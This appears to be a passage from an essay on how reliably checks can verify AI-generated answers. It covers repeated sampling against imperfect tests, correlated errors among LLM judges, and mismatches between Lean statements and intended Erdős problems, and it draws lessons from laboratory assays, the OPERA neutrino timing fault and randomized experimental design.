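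Because real problems vary in difficulty, answers that pass on later attempts are less trustworthy. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the problems and 1% of the time on the rest, and 5% of wrong answers pass. With one attempt per problem, about 6% of accepted answers are wrong. The share rises to 27% with up to ten attempts and to 42% with no limit. The model solves the easy problems almost at once, so nearly all later passes come from the hard ones, where 83% of accepted answers are wrong.

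Stroebl and colleagues observed this pattern on HumanEval, where most problems were either easy or very hard for the models. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found it in mathematics. Human experts checked a sample of the answers that had passed, and the more attempts a problem had needed, the more often the passing answer was wrong. Language models that checked the same answers underestimated the effect.

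Sampling therefore has a limit even when computing costs nothing. If a single answer from a strong model is right more often than a weak model's passing answers, no number of samples lets the weak model catch up. Stroebl and colleagues found this for several models compared with GPT-4o. They also calculated that if a wrong submission does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts is five or fewer for all four models they highlight. In the example where 5% of answers are right and 5% of wrong answers pass, the best number at that ratio is zero, because each attempt gains 0.05 on average and loses 4 × 0.0475 = 0.19.

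Iyengar turned this analysis into a method that uses a small trial with known answers to decide how to spend a fixed budget. On problems outside the trial, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best available plan. Every fixed rule, such as "always use the strongest model", lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Checking did harm when an agent had only one attempt at each SWE-bench issue. Filtering its patches with a language model cut its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct patches and the agent had nothing else to submit.

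### More tests and more judges

Adding tests can never increase the number of wrong programs that pass, provided the programs stay the same and must pass every test, but how much it helps varies. Wu and colleagues describe a study of 638 patches to Java programs, 381 of which earlier researchers had labelled wrong although they passed the original tests. Randomly generated tests caught 274 of the 381, or 72%. They also flagged 16 of the 257 patches labelled correct. On inspection, ten of those 16 turned out to be mislabelled, and the other six had been flagged in error.

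In the study by Wang and colleagues, the generated tests caught 45 of the 68 patches that had failed the developers' full tests. The other 23, about a third, were faulty but passed this second, quite different check. That share could be higher for errors that the developers' tests also miss.

Tests written by models often fail to separate good patches from bad ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates each generated test suite against several correct and incorrect patches for the same issue. Wu and colleagues report that the best configuration's tests distinguished the original code from the reference fix in 59% of tasks, but accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one in only 9%. Tests can also be too strict. In another experiment they describe, filtering patches with generated tests discarded four-fifths of the patches the benchmark would have accepted.

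#### Judges that make the same mistakes

Asking several language models to judge an answer works well only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight such judges on a Llama model's answers to 500 mathematics problems. On average, the judges accepted 50.7% of the wrong answers. If they had erred independently at that average rate, six or more of them would have accepted at most about 15% of the 11,015 wrong answers. Six or more actually accepted a third of them.

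A majority vote can't remove errors that most judges share. Iyengar compared one call to a random judge with the majority of nine such calls:

| Questions | Effect on accepting wrong answers | Effect on accepting right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | up from 50.7% to 53.4% | up from 93.1% to 95.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | down by 25% | up by 7% |

Voting makes accepted answers more accurate only if it raises the acceptance rate of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. In mathematics it fell slightly short of this, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. On the science questions, it raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points with 64 samples per question.

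Models that write answers also tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar estimated correlations of 0.67 to 0.96 between pairs of models' success rates on mathematics and programming problems. Mixing the answers of two of these models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, raised success in mathematics by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the gain of about 5 points expected if their failures had been independent.

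## Which premises of a soundness bound hold for experiments

Checking an AI system's answer to a question about the physical world may require an experiment. Suppose a system reports that a compound blocks an enzyme, and a chemist tests this with an assay, a standard laboratory measurement. The chemist adds the compound to the enzyme, and the claim passes if the enzyme's activity then reads below a cutoff. When the compound does nothing, random variation still brings the reading below the cutoff one time in five. If 0.2 were the soundness error and the assays were independent, a false claim would pass five assays in a row with probability at most 0.2⁵, or 0.00032.

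For an interactive proof, that calculation would be right, because five premises hold:

1. Everyone knows before the test what counts as a true claim.
2. The verifier carries out each check correctly.
3. The prover commits to its claim without knowing the coins.
4. Every false claim fails a random check with at least a known probability.
5. That probability holds after every possible history of earlier checks.

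In Freivalds' test, the definition of matrix multiplication determines which products are correct, a short proof bounds the probability of accepting a wrong one, and new random bits make that bound hold in every run. A chemist has to establish each of these premises separately, and for an ordinary assay some of them are false.

### The question and the statement tested

"The compound blocks the enzyme" could mean that it does so at any dose or only at a dose that a patient could tolerate, and in a test tube or in a living cell. The assay tests one of these versions. A pass does not test the others with any severity, even if the person who asked the question meant one of them.

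The same gap exists in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean checks a proof against a theorem written in Lean, so a proof that compiles may still prove the wrong theorem (*AIProver*, 2026). *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the precautions behind a benchmark of 68 open problems from Paul Erdős's collection. The benchmark's checker rejects a submission that proves a merely similar theorem, redefines a term to make the theorem trivial, or assumes the result as an axiom. Adamczewski and Bloom still have to trust the core of Lean, the checker and the sealed environment it runs in. For the theorem as written in Lean, the soundness error is about as small as anyone can make it, but none of these precautions can show that the Lean version states the intended problem.

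A well-documented case is Erdős Problem 124, which Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved in Lean in November 2025. In a discussion that Nguyễn (2025) opened on the Lean community's forum, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked someone to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy". Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, replied that the proof was correct, but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and the AI had solved the easier one. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection that supplied the Lean statement, reports that the statement also contained an extra hypothesis by mistake, though Aristotle's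 proof happened not to use it.

The collection now has 7,559 statements, and its maintainers have corrected 291 that didn't match the intended mathematics. One definition required all the coefficients of a polynomial to be odd, including those beyond its degree, which are zero and therefore even. No polynomial could satisfy it, so any theorem about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true. An audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that were unfaithful to their sources. Three of these were weaker than the intended claim, which makes a false acceptance possible, and four were impossible to prove, which is a failure of completeness. Weakened statements, at 3% of the sample, are a far bigger risk than an error in Lean itself.

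Ordinary words can also have several exact meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier search in which an AI system settled nine formal statements from seven Erdős problems. This unambiguously resolved only four of the problems. One of the others concerned the "density" of a set of numbers. The system disproved the statement under one definition of density and proved it under a second, and the statement remains open under a third.

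*LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind judged only 6.5% of 200 AI solutions to Erdős problems "meaningfully correct", and presents Lean proofs as the remedy. A Lean proof does rule out faulty reasoning, but the statement it proves can still differ from the intended problem.

The best protection is for other people to fix the statement before the prover starts. OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up under an outside force used a Lean statement that was already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection. Readers can see that the proof establishes two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem. For Erdős Problem 728, people agreed on the statement only after the first proof. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Aristotle's first proof settled one reading of a vague question, and a second proof two days later settled the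 agreed version. A chemist can likewise write down the dose, the conditions and the cutoff before the first assay, preferably with the person who wanted the answer.

### False claims that no measurement touches

In most assays, the chemist makes no random choices and follows a published procedure, so an AI system can know in advance exactly what the chemist will measure. The system may even have learned the claim from a paper that used the same assay. If the compound produced a misleading result then, it will do so again. The chemist can add some randomness by drawing doses at random after the system has committed to its answer, but this helps only if a false claim fails at some of the doses.

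Suppose the assay measures activity by the light the enzyme's product emits. A dark compound that absorbs this light will produce a low reading at every dose without affecting the enzyme. The figure of 0.2 was the pass rate for a compound that does nothing. The dark compound's pass rate is 1, so the assay's soundness error is also 1.

Freivalds' test and PCPs work because an encoding spreads a single error widely, but natural phenomena are not encoded this way. If a drug harms one person in 10,000, testing the other 9,999 will not reveal the harm, and a random sample of 1,000 patients has only a 9.5% chance of including anyone it harms. If the drug harms only infants and the trial admits only adults, that chance is zero, however large the trial.

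*The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay about mistakes in proofs, quotes a story by the mathematician Richard Hamming. A colleague asked Hamming to check a calculation of the probability that a test bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming found the arithmetic apparently correct but could not vouch for the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen, since no experiment had reached the necessary energies. The colleague replied that he wanted the arithmetic checked, not the physics. Repeating the arithmetic check would not have tested those formulas.

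#### Testing for one error at a time

Mayo's reply to this difficulty is to test for specific errors instead of looking for a single test of the whole claim. In *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, Mayo (2004) uses severe tests to check for errors such as mistakes about causes or about the assumptions of an experiment. Mayo's 1996 book calls this a piecemeal approach, in which experimenters ask one question at a time as they check the instruments, rule out outside influences and separate real effects from artefacts.

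Suppose the chemist lists ten ways the claim could be false and runs a separate test for each. If test i misses error i with probability at most εᵢ, whatever other errors are present, then a claim with error i passes all ten tests with probability at most εᵢ, because it has to pass test i. A claim with any of the ten errors therefore passes them all with probability at most the largest εᵢ. This is a soundness bound, and adding tests for more errors doesn't weaken it as long as each new test is equally good, although each extra test is another chance to reject a true claim.

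The bound covers only the errors on the list. The dark compound fails only if the chemist thought of absorbed light and measured the compound's colour. The definition of a matrix product covers every possible error, but an experimenter has to rely on knowledge of how assays go wrong, and random choices can't measure how complete that knowledge is. Mayo's approach therefore gives high severity to claims such as "the low reading is not due to the compound's colour". Many such claims together support the broader claim that the compound blocks the enzyme, but they don't provide a figure for it that would still hold for an error nobody has imagined.

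### Flaws that every repeat shares

Even a compound that does nothing may pass all five assays with a probability much higher than 0.2⁵, which would make the passes much weaker evidence. Suppose the chemist takes all the enzyme from one bottle, and there is a 2% chance that it has gone bad. Inactive enzyme gives a low reading whatever the compound does, so every assay would pass.

Let c be the probability of such a common cause, and let p be the probability that a false claim passes one assay without it. With probability c, all k assays pass. With probability 1 − c, the bottle is good, the assays are independent, and all k pass with probability pᵏ. Therefore

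error = c + (1 − c)pᵏ.

No number of repeats brings this below c. The table uses c = 0.02 and p = 0.2.

| Assays | Chance that a false claim passes all of them | Chance that it then passes the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.216 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.059 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.0216 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.0203 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.0200 | almost 1 |

The last column shows how the fifth premise fails. Each pass makes it more likely that the bottle is bad, so a false claim that has passed five assays is almost certain to pass a sixth. The severity is at most 0.98 after any number of passes, whereas multiplying the errors would give 0.9997 after five passes.

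The remedy is to vary whatever the repeats share. If the chemist uses a new bottle for each assay and the bottles go bad independently, a false claim passes all five assays with probability 0.216⁵, or about 0.0005. A warm delivery van could still spoil all five bottles at once, and that shared risk would again set a minimum error probability that more assays can't reduce.

The same problem arises in computing. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, apply the formula to Rabin's primality test, which passes a composite number with probability at most 1/4 in each round. Sixty-four rounds should reduce the error to 2⁻¹²⁸. But a random memory fault can change one bit of the program so that it accepts every number, and they estimate that this happens with probability 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month. The test reaches that level after about 21 rounds, and the other 43 reduce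 the overall error very little. Memory that detects single flipped bits ten times a second lowers the minimum error to about 2⁻¹⁰⁸.

The second premise, that the verifier makes no mistakes, matters most when a mistake affects every round. If the verifier makes occasional, independent mistakes on individual checks, as in the protocol for human reviewers, each pass is slightly weaker evidence, but repetition still reduces the soundness error.

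#### When agreement becomes suspicious

A shared flaw can also make extra passes count against a claim. Gunn and colleagues consider police line-ups in which each witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. One line-up in a hundred is biased, and then every witness picks the suspect with probability 90%, guilty or not. If half of all suspects are guilty, their figures give these probabilities of guilt when every witness picks the suspect:

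| Witnesses, all in agreement | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 20 | 50% |

The probability of guilt falls because honest witnesses to a real crime would rarely all agree. Ten identifications out of ten have a probability of about 0.5% if the suspect is guilty and 0.35% if innocent, so unanimity mostly indicates a biased line-up. The severity would be above 0.99 by Mayo's second condition alone. Her first condition has to be the one that rules out a severe test, because ten identifications fit guilt hardly better than innocence.

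#### Neutrinos that seemed to beat light

In 2011, a shared flaw affected measurements by the OPERA physics experiment. The experiment timed neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, over the 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory under Italy's Gran Sasso mountain. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have.

One worry was that CERN made the neutrinos in long pulses, so nobody knew exactly when each one had set out. The team repeated the measurement with pulses of only 3 nanoseconds. Scientific American's *Neutrino Experiment Replicates Faster-Than-Light Finding* reports that 20 neutrinos again arrived about 60 nanoseconds early. CERN said the test "confirms the accuracy of Opera's timing measurement", according to Research Professional News' *Cern baffled by repeated faster than light measurements* (2011). In Symmetry's *Faster-than-light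 neutrino measurement withstands new test* (2011), the president of Italy's nuclear physics institute said the result gave reason for more confidence, but he wanted measurements elsewhere in the world before a final word.

In *Contested 'faster-than-light' experiment yields results* (2011), Jenny Thomas of MINOS, a rival experiment, said that the repeat ruled out a problem with the structure of the beam but did not help to show whether the team had overlooked a systematic delay.

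*Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) gives the corrected account. A time signal from GPS satellites reached the underground clock through an 8.3-kilometre optical fibre. The fibre was not plugged in properly, so less light got through and the receiving circuit took about 73 nanoseconds longer to respond. The detector's clock therefore ran late and recorded every neutrino as early. The fault lasted from August 2008 to December 2011 and affected all 15,223 neutrinos in the main analysis and the 20 in the repeat. After the team corrected for it, and for an error in the clock's frequency that partly offset it, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, with uncertainties of about 7 nanoseconds from chance and 8 from the equipment.

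The repeat severely tested for error from the uncertain starting time but did not test for a late clock. More neutrinos would have reduced the random error without changing the 73 nanoseconds.

The team dated the fault using LVD, a neighbouring detector with its own clock. Some muons, particles produced by cosmic rays, crossed both detectors almost horizontally and should always have taken the same time to travel the 160 metres between them. The recorded time jumped in August 2008 and returned to normal in December 2011. *Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos* (2012) records that ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, timed seven neutrinos and found speeds compatible with that of light. These seven events were a better check than thousands more from OPERA could have been, because they didn't depend on OPERA's fibre.

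### Coins that an experimenter can toss

The chemist can restore a soundness bound for part of the claim by changing the design:

1. A colleague fills 16 vials with enzyme from one bottle.
2. The colleague chooses eight at random to receive the compound and gives the other eight only the liquid it comes in.
3. The colleague labels the vials with codes, and the chemist measures them without knowing what the codes mean.
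4. The claim passes only if the eight treated vials have the eight lowest readings.

If the compound has no effect on any reading, the 16 readings would have been the same whichever vials the colleague chose. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight vials out of 16, and at most one of them picks out the eight lowest readings, since a tie for eighth place counts as a failure. A false claim therefore passes with probability at most 1/12,870, or about 0.008%. The same bound holds if the compound only ever raises the readings.

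This is Fisher's tea-tasting argument, with vials in place of cups. The readings don't have to be normally distributed or independent. A bad bottle of enzyme makes all 16 vials read low, which no longer helps the claim. If the colleague makes a fresh random choice for a second run, the bound becomes about one in 166 million, even with the same bottle, because the two random choices are independent. The floor of 0.02 therefore no longer applies to this narrow claim.

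Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, and blinding helps keep them that way. A chemist who knew the codes might measure the treated vials later in the day, or repeat only the disappointing readings. Hidden controls test the procedure itself. If the colleague includes vials with a compound known to block the enzyme and the assay doesn't detect the effect, a negative result for the new compound is little evidence against it.

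Blinding alone doesn't put a bound on soundness error. In the second round of First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, thirty experts refereed 39 AI-written proofs double-blind. Blinding removes a source of favouritism but doesn't limit how often a referee overlooks a mistake.

The bound also does not rule out other ways the compound could affect the reading. A dark compound would still give the eight lowest readings even if it did not affect the enzyme, much as sugar in the milk-first cups would spoil the tea tasting. The claim that has passed a severe test is that adding the compound lowers the reading in at least some vials. To get closer to the original claim, the chemist can add a control group with a dark compound known not to affect the enzyme, which tests for one more specific error, as in Mayo's approach.

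A claim qualifies for a bound of this sort if the experimenter's own random choice decides what a false claim would have to match or avoid:

| Claim | Bound from the experimenter's coins? |
|---|---|
| Adding this compound lowers the assay's reading | yes, through random assignment |
| This person can taste whether the milk went in first | yes, through a hidden random order |
| Fewer than 5% of the tablets in this batch are faulty | yes, through random sampling and a reliable check of each tablet |
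| The compound blocks the enzyme | only against the other explanations that the controls cover |
| The drug is safe for people unlike those in the trial | no |
| Neutrinos travel faster than light | no |

The neutrino claim does not qualify because nobody can assign a speed to a neutrino. OPERA compared a measured time with a calculated one, so a constant delay of 73 nanoseconds directly changed the result. In the experiment with 16 vials, a constant error in the instrument affects both groups equally and cancels when they are compared.

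Random assignment gives no such bound for the claim that a compound has no effect. As at the water plant, the chemist can test severely only whether the effect is smaller than some stated size, and that requires knowing how much the readings vary.

### Worst case or typical case

Most wrong answers from AI systems are probably mistakes, not attempts to fool an assay. A user may therefore reasonably object that a bound against the cleverest possible liar is the wrong standard and that the measured false acceptance rate is more useful.

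The extra work that a worst-case bound requires supports the objection. Suppose an AI system compiles a table of 1,000 melting points, and its faulty tables typically have 5% of their entries wrong. Looking up 59 random entries has a 95% chance of finding an error in such a table. If only one entry is wrong, the same chance of finding it takes 950 lookups, enough to check 16 tables at 59 lookups each. Gunn and colleagues likewise reserve the worst-case figure for Rabin's primality test for cases where an adversary may have supplied the number.

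Mathematicians have long managed without worst-case protection. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* repeats a remark by Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, that most new results in the papers reviewed there were true, although perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. Mathematicians tend to try to prove true statements, so a faulty proof often does little harm. A soundness bound does not depend on which claims people put forward.

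But a test can select for the mistakes it misses without anyone intending it. In the assay example, let c now be the share of the system's wrong answers that concern dark compounds, which always pass. With c = 0.02 and p = 0.2, five assays accept only 2% of wrong answers on average. But if the system's developer has already run five such assays and discarded the answers that failed, 98% of the remaining wrong answers concern dark compounds. When the user runs five more assays, about 98% of those wrong answers pass, even though neither the assay nor the system has changed.

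A system that tries many compounds until one passes, or that learns from assay results, produces the same shift. Ordinary scientific caution also produces it. OPERA's physicists had looked hard for errors before announcing their result, so any remaining error was likely to be one that their usual checks could not find. The loose fibre was an accident, but repeating the measurement was no better at exposing it than at exposing a fault planted by an adversary.

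The false acceptance rate measured in a trial applies in use only if the wrong answers come from the same source as those in the trial and nobody has since filtered them with the same test. A new version of the model can break the first condition without any visible sign, as the higher false acceptance rates for stronger models on programming exercises suggest. If either condition is in doubt, the user needs protection that doesn't depend on how the errors arose.

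As in property testing, the user can settle for a bound that covers every table of melting points in which at least 5% of the entries are wrong, rather than every conceivable error. The same 59 lookups give this bound whatever caused the errors, provided that the system has finished the table before the lookups begin and that the reference values are right.

The chemist can similarly separate the question of whether the compound changes the reading from the question of why it does. Random assignment bounds the error on the first question even in the worst case, and requires eight extra vials and a colleague's time. There is no such bound for the second question, so the chemist has to estimate how often the system proposes compounds that interfere with the assay. If 2% of the system's wrong answers are of that sort, a second assay that doesn't use light will probably reduce the error more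 than any number of extra vials.
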